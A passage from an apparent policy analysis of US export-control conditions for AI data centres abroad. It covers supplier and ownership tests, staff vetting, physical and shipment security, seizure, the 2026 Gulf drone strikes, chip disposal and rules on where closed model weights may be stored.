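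This omission was probably made for practical reasons. The market-research firm LightCounting ranked InnoLight, a Chinese company, as the world's largest supplier of transceivers in 2023, and seven of its top ten were Chinese. The ranking includes sales to telephone companies, so it does not measure the Chinese share in AI data centres, but an operator that had to avoid all these firms would have had few suppliers left. The security risk is moderate. A transceiver has its own firmware and carries all the traffic on its link, so a malicious one could corrupt data or fail on command. Using it to send stolen weights out of the building would be harder, because its only connection is the link it serves.

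US pressure on these parts is growing. Li (2026) reports in *FCC 26-50 extends US tech controls to chips, optical transceivers* that the FCC is examining chips, firmware and ownership of the design as well as the brand, which creates new compliance risks for transceiver makers. Since 13 October 2026 the FCC has refused to authorise many devices that contain "logic-bearing components" from companies named on the Covered List. Within days it blocked a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter because each had a chip from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. Legal 500 notes that there is no complete list of affected component makers, and that Huawei did not mention HiSilicon in its 2023 filing of its affiliates. An operator trying to satisfy paragraph 3 at the component level would have to open its equipment or trust its suppliers' answers.

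In the supplier clause, BIS asked where the producer has its headquarters, so the place of assembly makes no difference. A Taiwanese contractor could build servers in China for an American company, and neither company would count as Chinese. A harder case is a Chinese company's subsidiary in Thailand with its own local head office. The clause refers only to companies "headquartered in" the excluded places, so read literally, it would let the subsidiary through. BIS would surely have resisted that reading, but it knew how to rule it out, since it also asked about the ultimate parent in paragraph 8 of the same document.

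A brand's headquarters can also be ambiguous. Lenovo is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and has major headquarters in both Beijing and North Carolina. Whether a Lenovo server with Nvidia chips breaks the rule depends on the meaning of "headquartered", which BIS did not define in the supplement.

Who wrote a server's firmware may matter more for security than where its supplier is based, because an attacker who controls the baseboard management controller can bypass the operating system. An American brand may employ engineers in China to write its code, and the supplier rule would not apply to them. A country-based rule can exclude a supplier that a hostile government may be able to command, but signed firmware and independent code review protect against tampering wherever the engineers work.

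**Chinese transformers, batteries and cooling equipment** do not appear in the chip or networking categories of paragraph 3, and the Covered List did not include power equipment until July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the inverter entry now covers only devices that can both feed electricity to the public grid and communicate remotely. It considers ordinary rectifiers and uninterruptible power supplies, which keep servers running through an outage, less likely to be covered. A large battery installation that also sells power to the grid might have a covered inverter, but Chinese battery cells, transformers and chillers would remain outside the rule.

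Suppliers in embargoed countries are hard to avoid. The International Energy Agency estimates that China made more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries in 2024, though most went into cars and many data centres still use lead-acid backup batteries. A transformer or chiller gives its maker no direct way to copy model weights, but the maker could use it to shut down the servers if its control system accepts commands from outside. Without cooling, AI servers overheat within minutes. An operator can reduce that risk by disconnecting the maintenance link or supervising all of the supplier's access, which costs much less than replacing the equipment.

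The US government has treated its own grid more cautiously. Executive Order 14420, issued in August 2026, gave the Energy Department power over grid equipment whose designer, maker or supplier is owned by, controlled by, directed by or subject to the legal jurisdiction of a Covered Foreign Entity (White House, 2026). The order also covers firmware, maintenance services and remote access. White & Case's *President Trump orders potential restrictions on certain foreign electric power equipment* lists transformers, generators and battery storage among the products covered. Sxcoal's *US bans foreign-made large power grid equipment over security concerns* reports that the order applies to equipment at 69 kilovolts and above and excludes local distribution. The Energy Department has until 24 December to publish rules on which countries and companies are covered, according to McGuireWoods (2026).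 The order concerns the US power system, so it does not apply to a data centre in Malaysia.

These measures use quite different tests for what makes a product foreign or hostile, and the same factory can pass one and fail another.

| Measure | Test | American firm's factory in China | Chinese firm's subsidiary in Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement No. 10, chips and networking | Headquarters of the producer | Passes | Unclear; the clause omits the ultimate parent |
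| Covered List, older entries | Named companies and their affiliates | Passes unless named | Fails if the parent is named |
| Covered List, newer entries | Place of production | Fails | Fails |
| Executive Order 14420 | Ownership, control, jurisdiction or direction | May fail, depending on the coming rules | Probably fails |

### G42 removes its Huawei equipment

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, went through a similar process before BIS wrote the supplement. It had bought equipment from Huawei and held investments in Chinese technology companies, and by 2023 American officials worried that US technology might pass through it to China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. The next month the chairman of the US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider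 restrictions on the company. By February 2024 G42 had reported selling its stakes in Chinese companies.

Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed a binding security agreement that they had worked out with the American and Emirati governments. The New York Times reported that the terms included removing Chinese equipment from G42's operations. G42 had begun removing the equipment before the investment, but it may not have finished when the parties signed.

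G42's choice is good evidence that a company will give up a major Chinese supplier when access to American chips and capital depends on it. It is weaker evidence that an ordinary operator could do the same, because G42 had the support of a wealthy state, and neither G42 nor Microsoft published a list of what G42 removed, the cost, or the results of an independent inspection. The sale of the investments also exposes a gap in paragraph 3. Bloomberg reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, took over the fund that had held G42's Chinese stakes. BIS's wording covers an operator's parents and subsidiaries but does not mention sister companies with the same ultimate backer.

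### Owners

BIS borrowed its main ownership test from the rules for American companies that handle classified work. Those companies must show that they are not under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) to a degree that endangers secrets. Officials look at several factors together:

- the foreign government's record of espionage against American targets
- the company's record on technology transfer and compliance with US law
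- the sensitivity of the information it would handle
- the size and nature of the foreign interest, up through every parent company
- whether a foreign government owns or controls any part of it

In paragraph 13, BIS added the operator's financial viability, counterintelligence concerns about its managers and owners, and any other means of influence. Financial viability matters because a company running out of money may accept an investor it would otherwise refuse.

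A contractor with a foreign shareholder can often keep its clearance for classified work by adopting a board resolution that shuts the shareholder out of sensitive matters, or by handing the shareholder's votes to cleared American citizens. BIS instead required "no" FOCI factors related to Macau or a D:5 country, and did not mention these remedies. An American contractor that took the proper steps would be unlikely to lose its clearance over a Chinese fund's 4 percent stake with no board seat or special rights. Under paragraph 13, the same stake might disqualify a data-centre operator, depending on whether BIS counted it as a FOCI factor.

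BIS presumably did not intend to disqualify every company with a Chinese shareholder, since paragraph 3 requires operators to report such stakes. Operators must report shares and contingent interests held by companies from embargoed countries or by parties on US sanctions lists, as well as debts owed to them. Investments under 1 percent or $1 million, whichever is lower, are exempt, but only if the operator's shares trade mainly on an exchange in the United States or a close partner country. A private company must therefore report a stake of any size.

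The exemption stops at 1 percent of a company's value or $1 million, whichever is smaller. The dollar limit therefore applies to any company worth more than $100 million, and for a company worth $50 billion it equals 0.002 percent of the shares. BIS also required operators to add together the holdings of affiliated investors, and those of different bodies of the same government.

No large listed company could do this reliably. Investors hold shares through brokers and custodians, and US securities law generally makes them identify themselves only above 5 percent. An operator could ask its registrar and its larger investors, but it might never learn of a Chinese insurer with $2 million of stock in a custodian's name. A reporting threshold nearer 5 percent, plus a requirement to report any board seat or veto right whatever the size of the stake, would have given BIS most of the useful information.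 Influence usually comes from those rights or from a large loan, and rarely from a stake as small as 0.002 percent of the votes.

Current law relies mainly on a simpler ownership test, based on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Under the January 2026 licensing policy, according to Pillsbury, that location alone can make an application ineligible for case-by-case review. Under the November rule, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters must also obtain records showing whether a data centre's customers have direct or indirect owners from the excluded countries.

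BIS has also adopted a 50 percent test for companies owned by listed parties. Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Publishes Interim Final Rule Implementing "Affiliate" Rule* (2025) explains that the test adds stakes together, so a joint subsidiary is restricted if two listed companies own 25 percent each. A large minority stake or a shared director is only a warning sign that the exporter must resolve. BIS suspended the test for a year from November 2025 and, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025), scheduled its return for 10 November 2026. A percentage test is easier to apply than FOCI but also easier to avoid, since an investor can stop at 49 percent and negotiate the right to choose the chief executive.

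### Partners

BIS treated military and civilian partners very differently. In paragraph 2 it required the operator to have no ties to "military end users" or "military-intelligence end users", including research agreements and joint activities. The ban extends to employees "in their professional capacities", which excludes social contact outside work. An engineer who writes a paper with a colleague at a Chinese military academy could therefore put the company's status at risk.

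Unlike the other conditions, paragraph 2 does not refer to Macau or Group D:5. BIS took its terms from sections 744.21 and 744.22 of the EAR, which restrict exports to the armed forces and military intelligence of particular countries. But the definition of a military end user in section 744.21(g) refers to national armed services, police and intelligence bodies without naming a country. The sensible reading is that the ban applies only to the countries those sections restrict, though BIS should have stated this limit. Under the definition alone, a cloud company would lose its status for serving the Pentagon. BIS can't have meant that, because the largest American cloud companies all have defence contracts and were obvious candidates for the status.

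Paragraph 3 permitted civilian partnerships as long as the operator notified the US government of "all cooperative activities, such as joint ventures" with companies from embargoed countries or parties on the sanctions lists. BIS set no minimum size for an activity. A joint data centre with a Beijing company would clearly count, and a shared seat on a technical standards committee might. Disclosure allowed BIS to judge each partnership on its facts, but BIS published no criteria for when a disclosed partnership would cause an operator to lose its status.

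BIS also restricted the operator's own investments by making applicants follow Treasury Department rules as if they were US persons. Since January 2025, those rules have prohibited US persons from making certain investments in Chinese companies that work on advanced semiconductors, quantum technology or AI, and have required notice of others. The rules exist because an investor can bring expertise and contacts as well as money. An Emirati applicant could no longer finance a Chinese AI laboratory that an American company would have to avoid, and it had to send any required notice to BIS.

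BIS also removed an exception for transactions involving countries whose own measures the Treasury accepts. A Japanese operator could not have relied on Japanese investment controls, even if the Treasury found them good enough for an American investor. The removal made BIS's condition stricter for foreign companies than the Treasury rule is for American ones, and BIS did not explain why. As first issued, the Treasury rules covered only China, including Hong Kong and Macau, so this part of the independence condition did not extend to the rest of Group D:5.

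### Staff

In paragraph 18 BIS required a vetting plan for everyone with access to the data centre or its systems. The specific rules then depended on a person's history:

- People under US Treasury sanctions should not get unescorted access.
- The same applied to anyone who had worked for a government, military or intelligence service in Macau or a D:5 country, or for a party on the Entity List or a US sanctions list.
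- People who had worked for any other company with headquarters in an embargoed country needed extra vetting of their continuing ties, obligations and incentives.

The exclusions had no time limit and applied whatever the person's former job was. Iran and Eritrea conscript their citizens, so an Iranian engineer who did his compulsory service twenty years ago could not enter the server hall unescorted. A nurse from a Chinese public hospital who retrained as a technician might count as a former government employee. Because Huawei is on the Entity List, the rule would also exclude all former staff of a company that employs around 200,000 people, including those who left before BIS listed it in 2019. In places where Huawei built much of the telecoms network, many of the engineers with suitable experience have worked for it.

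The rule is looser for remote staff. BIS tied the exclusions to unescorted access to the data centre, while remote administrators came only under the general vetting plan. Yet an administrator in another country may be able to copy files and change permissions across the whole cluster, which is much more than a technician replacing a fan can do. An operator could comply with the wording of paragraph 18 by keeping a former Huawei engineer out of the server hall, even if it gave him the administrator password. A better rule would base vetting on what staff are able to do, with the strictest checks for anyone who can reach model weights or firmware.

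BIS also required a programme against insider threats, based on a CISA guide that focuses on employees' conduct. A company trains staff to recognise warning signs such as unexplained downloads, financial distress or serious grievances, and a team from the security, personnel and legal departments assesses each report and decides how to respond. This method can catch an employee with a clean history who takes a bribe after he is hired, whom screening by past employer would miss. A competent intelligence service would try to recruit someone who passes that screening.

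### Is this kind of vetting lawful?

An operator that followed paragraph 18 might break the employment law of its host country. Many countries forbid discrimination by national or ethnic origin. Some also prohibit rules that look neutral but mainly disadvantage one group, unless the employer can justify them as proportionate. Nearly everyone who has worked for the Chinese government is Chinese, so a ban on its former employees could fall into this category. European data protection law creates a further difficulty, because it lets a company process personal data to meet a legal obligation only if that obligation comes from European or national law. An American export condition would not qualify, so an operator in Europe would need another legal basis for its checks.

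BIS's defenders can reply that paragraph 18 does not mention nationality. A Chinese citizen who has always worked for Singaporean companies passes the employer test, while a Malaysian who once worked for Huawei fails it. The rule also restricts only unescorted access, so an excluded person can keep a job that doesn't require it. The danger has some basis in law, since China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens and organisations to support intelligence work. Someone with a pension, family or unfinished business in China may find it hard to refuse a request for such support.

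These arguments justify asking about a person's ties, but not treating every past job as a permanent tie. American controls on weapons exports had already raised this problem. In the 2000s employees in Canada brought human-rights complaints against defence contractors that had kept them from certain work because of their country of birth. Australian tribunals gave several contractors exemptions from discrimination law so that they could comply with the American rules.

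In 2011 the US State Department gave foreign contractors the option of screening employees for substantive contacts with embargoed countries, such as regular travel, continuing business relationships or payments from a government. Under that rule, nationality alone does not bar an employee.

The same solution would work for data centres, and BIS already had half of it in paragraph 18, where the extra vetting for former employees of ordinary Chinese companies covers continuing ties and incentives. If BIS had applied that test to conscripts and former Huawei staff too, it could still have kept out people with current ties to a hostile state, with much less risk of conflict with local law. But somebody has to judge each case, and a small operator may do it badly. Some governments would prefer a fixed rule for that reason.

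### A list that changes

All these tests except the military one depend largely on which countries are in Group D:5, so their results can change even when the people and companies concerned have not. BIS's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) removed Cambodia from the group with effect from 3 February 2026. The State Department had lifted the arms embargo in November 2025, citing Cambodia's pursuit of peace and its renewed defence cooperation with the United States. In October 2025, paragraph 18 would have barred a former Cambodian civil servant from unescorted access, but Cambodia's removal from the group eliminated that ground for exclusion.

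The embargo-related restrictions on Cambodia stopped applying about three months before BIS updated its table, because a note to Group D:5 makes the State Department's list of embargoed countries decisive wherever the two differ. Under the same note, if the State Department embargoes a new country, companies from that country are excluded immediately, even if BIS takes months to update its table. BIS provided no transition period in the supplement for an operator whose main investor or network supplier becomes excluded this way.

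Geopolitechs' *Cambodia being removed from EAR Group D:5 and the Geopolitics in it* calls the removal a clear loosening, but Cambodia remains in Group D:1, for national-security concerns, and the limits on exports to its military and military-intelligence bodies still apply. Under the sensible reading of paragraph 2, an operator would no longer have had to report a Cambodian shareholder, but a research agreement with the Cambodian army would still have disqualified it.

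Even specialists can miss such a change. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's note of 24 November, lists Cambodia among 24 countries in Group D:5 "as of the date of the IFR", meaning the new rule on remote access. This appears to be a mistake, because BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, as it stood in late August, gives Cambodia a single mark, which the February rule assigns to D:1. The Vanguard USA, relying on TechCrunch, counts 22 countries, so removing Cambodia from Katten's list would still leave one country too many to match. A company that relied on Katten's list would apply for licences it didn't need, and one that used an old list after the State Department had added a country could ship chips illegally. It is therefore safer to check the State Department's current list before each transaction.

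## Physical security of the site and of the chips

A data centre with no suppliers, owners or staff from embargoed countries can still lose its chips to burglars, corrupt hauliers or the host country's police. BIS addressed these risks in paragraph 16 of Supplement No. 10 (shipment), parts of paragraph 14 (the site) and paragraph 17 (disposal). According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS had presented the Data Center VEU programme as a way to ensure high standards of physical and cyber security wherever advanced AI systems run.

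The rules for shipping and disposal would have taken effect eight months before the rules for the building, so a carefully guarded shipment of chips could have arrived at a site with no perimeter alarm.

### Shipment

Paragraph 16 made the operator responsible for the chips while they were in transit. It had to agree a shipment security plan with the chip provider, covering:

- "validated" shipping companies
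- a chain of custody, so that somebody is answerable for the goods at every handover
- measures against theft and tampering
- an inspection and inventory on arrival
- a report to BIS within 30 days of any theft, loss or tampering.

BIS did not specify who validates a shipping company, or whether the 30-day reporting deadline runs from the incident or from its discovery. Either way, the deadline is long, because a stolen pallet can cross several borders in a month. An operator that has to tell its insurer promptly could tell BIS at the same time.

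An inventory reveals theft much more reliably than tampering. A 2010 NSA document, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes how agency staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to a target, installed implants, repacked the equipment and sent it on. The buyer would still have received the right number of boxes, so counting them would not have revealed the tampering.

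To catch an implant like that, an operator has to open servers, compare the circuit boards with the manufacturer's reference images, and check the firmware's signature. The signature check alone may miss a device added to the board if the firmware is unchanged. Opening every server is slow, and checking a sample gives only moderate protection. If a spy alters 5 servers in a consignment of 1,000 and the operator opens 100 at random, the operator has about a 41 percent chance of opening an altered one. Raising that chance to 90 percent would require opening about 370. BIS required an inspection but did not specify how thorough it had to be.

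### Three sections of a military building standard

BIS required the building to comply with three sections of Unified Facilities Criteria 4-010-05, the US military's standard for rooms that hold especially sensitive intelligence or secret programmes. DoD's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) is the current edition.

- **Section 3-4.4.1, variations in perimeter walls.** The US intelligence agencies publish suggested drawings for standard and enhanced walls. Builders may depart from the drawings if the wall still meets the security standard, for example by using thicker studs in a tall wall.
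- **Section 3-4.6.10, emergency exits.** The doors must have no hardware on the outside, an approved deadbolt, and an alarm that works at all hours and alerts people nearby. DoD also recommends a short delay before the door opens, where the fire code allows it.
- **Section 3-4.17.3, intrusion detection.** Sensors must cover perimeter doors and any opening large enough for a person. Motion sensors must cover the places where assets are stored or the paths to them. The system must be independent of those that protect other facilities.

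BIS seems to have cited the wrong section on walls. Section 3-4.4.1 mostly lets builders vary a design. The main duty is in the parent section, 3-4.4, which BIS did not cite. There, DoD requires solid walls from the true floor to the true ceiling, so that nobody can climb over a partition above the ceiling tiles. BIS also left out section 3-4.12, under which DoD requires bars, mesh or similar protection across most vents and ducts larger than 96 square inches (about 620 square centimetres). An air-cooled data centre may have many such openings. Under the section on intrusion detection, an opening large enough for a person needs a sensor but not a barrier.

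BIS applied a standard for military secrets to companies that rent out servers, probably because it wanted protection against spies as well as burglars. DoD designs these rooms to resist forced and covert entry, and to show visible evidence of any secret entry. That evidence is useful where an intruder may want to copy model weights or plant a device and leave everything else untouched. The standard also already existed, so BIS did not have to write its own.

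Other parts of the DoD rules would suit a server hall poorly. They require walls that stop people outside from overhearing conversations, and they ban cameras inside the perimeter, whereas a commercial operator relies on cameras to watch its technicians. BIS avoided the camera ban by citing only three sections of the rules. BIS also banned windows in server core areas, which is stricter than DoD's approach of allowing sealed and obscured windows and requiring alarms on those within 18 feet of the ground. The window ban is a small burden for operators because servers don't need daylight.

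The section on intrusion detection would have caused more trouble abroad. Its subsections require installation to UL 2050, an American alarm standard whose text, DoD notes, goes only to people with relevant involvement in national industrial security. Only cleared personnel may change the alarm settings, and a US accrediting official must approve the plans in advance. A Malaysian operator has no accrediting official and no staff with American clearances, and may be unable to obtain the standard. BIS may have meant to include only the section's main text, but it didn't say so.

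### Guards, alarms and the 15-minute response

BIS let operators secure the perimeter with either 24-hour guard patrols or a detection system, such as fence sensors, with a 15-minute response time. Operators that used a detection system still needed some guards, because one of the nine controls BIS added to FedRAMP High requires guards at chosen entrances around the clock.

US rules for storing Top Secret documents also allow guards 15 minutes to respond to some alarms. Those documents are often in an approved safe, which takes time to open. An alarm is useful only if the barriers delay an intruder for longer than the guards take to arrive, and BIS set a response time without specifying how long the barriers must delay an intruder.

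Suppose an intruder sets off the fence alarm, forces a door and reaches the servers eight minutes later, seven minutes before the guards arrive. An Nvidia server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so even a gang would struggle to take many in that time, but one person could remove dozens of storage drives. Encryption would make the drives useless to him if the keys were stored elsewhere. Locked cages around the racks or guards stationed closer would stop him from taking the drives.

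Guards cost little compared with the site they protect. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* gives an estimate of at least $50 billion for each gigawatt of AI capacity, including the servers. Staffing one guard post continuously takes 8,760 hours a year. At an assumed wage cost of $30 an hour, ten posts would cost about $2.6 million a year, or roughly 0.005 percent of the investment in a one-gigawatt site. The operator of a large site therefore has little reason to save money by accepting a slower response, though ten posts would be a burden for the operator of a small one.

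### Bribed technicians and hidden devices

Walls and guards work well against thieves and fairly well against spies who have to break in. They do much less to stop a bribed technician, because he is allowed inside. Cameras, exit searches, a rule that nobody works alone and a careful count of the chips are more useful against this threat.

A dishonest technician could steal working chips by labeling them as faulty. If a site has 20,000 chips and 3 percent fail each year, 600 leave the building for legitimate reasons, and another 20 wouldn't make the total look unusual. Paragraph 10 required operators to report lost, damaged, failed or resold chips every six months, but a total doesn't show whether a discarded chip still worked. A second employee could test each chip before it leaves.

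A technician can also bring something in to tamper with a server. In paragraph 14(d), BIS required "software and hardware mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering, such as illicit modification." Operators can detect tampering with seals and switches that show somebody has opened a server's lid, and with a root of trust, which can reveal altered firmware. Defeating tampering is harder. The hardware security modules that banks use can erase their encryption keys when somebody opens the case. But an AI server needs frequent repairs, so its operator would have to either erase and restore the keys each time or let authorised staff, who may include a bribed technician, switch the protection off.

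BIS gave no test for compliance with paragraph 14(d), so an operator that put numbered stickers on its servers and one that checked every circuit board could both have claimed to comply.

### Seizure by the host government

In paragraph 14(c), BIS required the operator to have "procedures in place to address and prevent seizure of chips." It did not define seizure, which could include creditors claiming a bankrupt company's servers, police removing some as evidence, or a government nationalising the whole site.

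An operator can prepare for attempts by creditors to seize the chips by excluding them from its loan collateral, and for attempts by police by having lawyers ready to contest a warrant. It has no comparable defense against a government that sends soldiers, because private guards who resisted them would be breaking local law and would lose anyway.

If the host government seizes a site, the company can still limit what the government gains. Staff in another country could delete the model weights and encryption keys before anyone copies them, although deleting data after a court has ordered its preservation may be a crime in the host country. The chips would keep working, as Nvidia stated in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switch. A seized cluster would no longer get repairs or updates from the manufacturer, but it could probably run for years with parts taken from broken servers.

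Aircraft leasing companies faced a similar problem in 2022. When Western governments imposed sanctions on Russia over its invasion of Ukraine, the companies cancelled Russian airlines' leases on about 400 aircraft, worth roughly $10 billion. Russia allowed the airlines to register the planes in Russia and keep flying them. The leasing companies' contracts entitled them to take the planes back, but most of the planes were in Russia and the companies had no way to remove them.

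The stronger protection against seizure was in paragraph 12. A company could keep its national status only while its host government had an arrangement with the United States. If either side withdrew, BIS could revoke the status. Revocation does not recover any chips, but it threatens the supply of new ones, which a government that wants to stay competitive in AI will need every few years. The threat is much weaker against a government that has already decided to break with Washington or expects to lose access whatever it does.

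### Air attack: the Gulf in 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* (Tom's Hardware), citing the Uptime Institute, calls this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

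AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports, citing AWS, that the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that water from fire suppression caused further damage. AWS divides each region into at least three zones, all within 100 kilometres of each other, so that the others can take over if one fails. According to Tom's Hardware, the drones disabled two of the three UAE zones at once, which was more than the design allowed for.

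The effects lasted much longer than AWS's first reports suggested. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that disruption to a second Bahrain zone in April took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS said it could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, although most customers had already moved. That month The Wall Street Journal counted more than 130 AWS services still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain. AWS had restored only five in each.

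The drones may have destroyed little computing equipment. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech article based on an internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider, reports that the direct hit on one UAE building disabled 14 server racks and affected five more. This second-hand account describes the hit on a second UAE building as indirect, whereas AWS said publicly that drones had struck both buildings directly. If the numbers are right, most of the delay came from repairing the structure, power and cooling while the fighting continued.

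These were ordinary cloud facilities. The Wall Street Journal points out that AI data centres tend to be more expensive, and also far larger, which makes them easier targets. At $50 billion a gigawatt, the 5-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi would cost at least $250 billion and would stand within 200 miles of Iran.

Ties to the United States can also make a site a target. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed that it chose the Bahrain site because AWS ran American military work there, and AWS declined to comment. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the Guard later published a list of 18 potential targets, including American technology companies and G42, which had given up Chinese equipment to reassure Washington. Conditions that tie an operator more closely to the United States may reduce the risk of espionage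 but increase the risk of bombing.

In paragraph 14(e), BIS required operators to analyse threats, vulnerabilities, probabilities and consequences, including an adversary's ability to "exploit or damage" their assets. A competent analysis of a site in Abu Dhabi would have considered Iranian drones. But BIS required no particular defence against drones and did not set a level of risk at which the operator had to build somewhere else. AP notes that guards, fences, cameras and alarms are there to keep out intruders.

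This emphasis is reasonable because export controls are meant to keep chips and weights from hostile users, and a destroyed chip is no use to anyone. A strike that only damages the building is a harder case. It may leave the walls open and the alarms without power while unvetted firefighters and repair crews walk past drives that still hold data. DoD requires 24 hours of backup power for an alarm system, but AWS's sites had problems for months. BIS could have required a plan for guarding a damaged site and counting the surviving chips. That would cost far less than air defence and would serve the purpose of an export control more directly.

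Emirati officials have suggested building underground and placing drone defences near data centres, according to The Wall Street Journal. EnterpriseAM, citing Reuters, reports that the UAE may also spread the 5-gigawatt campus across the country. Dispersal would limit the damage from one strike but give the operator more perimeters and more cable between sites to protect. Construction across the Gulf has generally continued despite a sharp rise in insurance costs, so investors apparently still consider the risk worth taking.

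### Choosing the site

The choice of location protects against bombing and seizure more than anything an operator can add to the building. *Data Center Security Principles*, a 2026 guide from the Security Industry Association, an American trade body, makes the choice of location its first principle. It recommends that security staff take part before the company buys land or signs a lease, and that the company consider the threats to the site, its neighbours and its jurisdiction. It also recommends avoiding places that the company can make safe only by spending excessively on other protections.

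BIS controlled location mainly through country-wide exclusions and caps. Within a permitted country, an operator could build next to a military base or a hostile border without breaking any of the 19 conditions. Requiring a short siting report that explained why the company had rejected safer places would have filled much of this gap.

The other eleven principles are familiar, such as using several layers of defence, giving each person only the access they need, and recovering quickly at an alternate site. They include no response times, wall designs or cost figures, so an assessor could not certify a building against them. The Security Industry Association intends them as a basis for more detailed guidance. It favours controls that match a formal assessment of each site's risks, whereas BIS imposed the same window and guard rules in Norway and the UAE.

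In its later policy on chips for China, BIS (2026) instead asks the recipient for "sufficient security procedures." This lets an operator adapt its defences to the site, but makes applications harder to compare and weak ones harder to refuse. A better policy would combine a few fixed minimums that any visitor can check with a risk assessment for everything that depends on the location.

### Disposal

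In paragraph 17, BIS required "verifiable" procedures for sanitising and disposing of old chips, so that these chips would not enable prohibited activities or cause anyone to exceed the caps on computing power.

Sanitising equipment means removing the data from it. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so most of the sensitive data left in a retired server is on its storage drives, with some in the small chips that hold firmware. NIST's guidelines, SP 800-88, describe three methods: overwriting the data, erasing it so thoroughly that a laboratory cannot recover it, and destroying the device. FedRAMP High already requires operators to sanitise storage media, so paragraph 17 mainly concerns the accelerator itself.

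An accelerator with no data on it is still a powerful computer. An H100 scores about 16,000 TPP whether it is new or six years old. A site that replaces 20,000 H100s has to dispose of chips totaling 320 million TPP, almost 27 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

The operator could shred the chips, return them to the manufacturer or sell them to a permitted buyer, and BIS did not say which it preferred or what evidence would make the disposal verifiable. Shredding is the easiest to check, because a witness can record the serial numbers and watch. It also destroys the chips' resale value, so operators would usually rather sell. US export controls still apply to a chip after the sale, but a buyer without the operator's status would not have made the same promises about guards, alarms or disposal.

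## Rules for storing and guarding model weights

The weights of an advanced model are expensive to produce but easy to carry away. A training run of 10^26 operations, for example, would take nearly five months on 20,000 H100 chips, each running at 40 percent of its peak speed of about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the computing alone would cost about $140 million. If the finished model had a trillion weights of one byte each, they would fit on a one-terabyte drive small enough for a pocket.

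BIS controls chips partly to stop hostile states from training advanced models, and a state that has copied a model's weights no longer needs to train it. Extending export controls to weights was a smaller legal step than it may seem, because US export rules have long covered software, source code and technical data sent electronically, as Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*.

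### Control number 4E091

Control number 4E091 applied to the weights of what BIS called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it depended on three tests:

- **Training compute.** The developer had used more than 10^26 operations to train the model.
- **Closed weights.** The weights were not widely available. Models that anyone can download, called open-weight models, were exempt.
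- **Strength.** The model was more powerful than the best open-weight model. A weaker closed model was exempt even if its training had passed 10^26 operations.

The threshold in the third test rose whenever a developer released a stronger open model, so the control covered only closed models stronger than the best open model at the time.

BIS required a licence to export controlled weights to any country, and it presumed it would refuse licences for countries outside a short list of allies, as Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* explains. Under a licence exception, companies from the United States and certain partner countries did not need a licence unless they were exporting to an arms-embargoed country. The control also covered models trained abroad in facilities built around US chips. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* added a warning sign telling cloud companies to be careful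 when helping certain foreign customers train a 4E091 model.

Under these rules, an Emirati laboratory that trained a closed model on Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi would have needed an American licence to send the weights to its own branch in India, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. But the laboratory could have published the same weights for anyone to download, including people in China, because 4E091 did not cover open models and BIS also exempted intentional publication from Supplement No. 10.

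Treating open and closed models differently is easier to defend if the open models are clearly weaker than the controlled closed ones, as they were in January 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models at the time, was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the threshold.

### Where an operator could keep the weights

In paragraph 8 of Supplement No. 10, BIS limited where a company with Data Center VEU status could store or send the weights of a 4E091 model. The company could use any facility in the United States or 18 close partners, including Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It could also use a facility elsewhere, except in Macau or a D:5 country, if a company from the United States or a partner country owned or operated the facility and the facility met the requirements on baseline security, AI-specific cybersecurity and personnel.

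| Data centre | Could it hold 4E091 weights? |
|---|---|
| Malaysian company's site in Japan | Yes, because of its location |
| German company's site in Malaysia | Yes, if it met the security requirements |
| Malaysian company's building in Malaysia, run by an American cloud company | Yes, on the same terms |
| Malaysian company's own site in Malaysia | No |
| American company's site in China | No |

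The fourth case matters most commercially. G42 could have won national status for its data centres in Abu Dhabi, bought a large number of Nvidia chips and rented them out. But even if it had passed every security test, it couldn't have hosted the weights of the most advanced closed models there unless a company such as Microsoft ran the site.

BIS presumably wanted an operator that American or allied courts could reach, which is an advantage if the host government demands a copy of the weights. But "owned or operated" is a loose way to ensure that courts have this reach. A Japanese investment fund could own a building and leave a local company to run it day to day, with the local staff holding all the passwords, and the site would have met the ownership condition.

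### Dedicated devices

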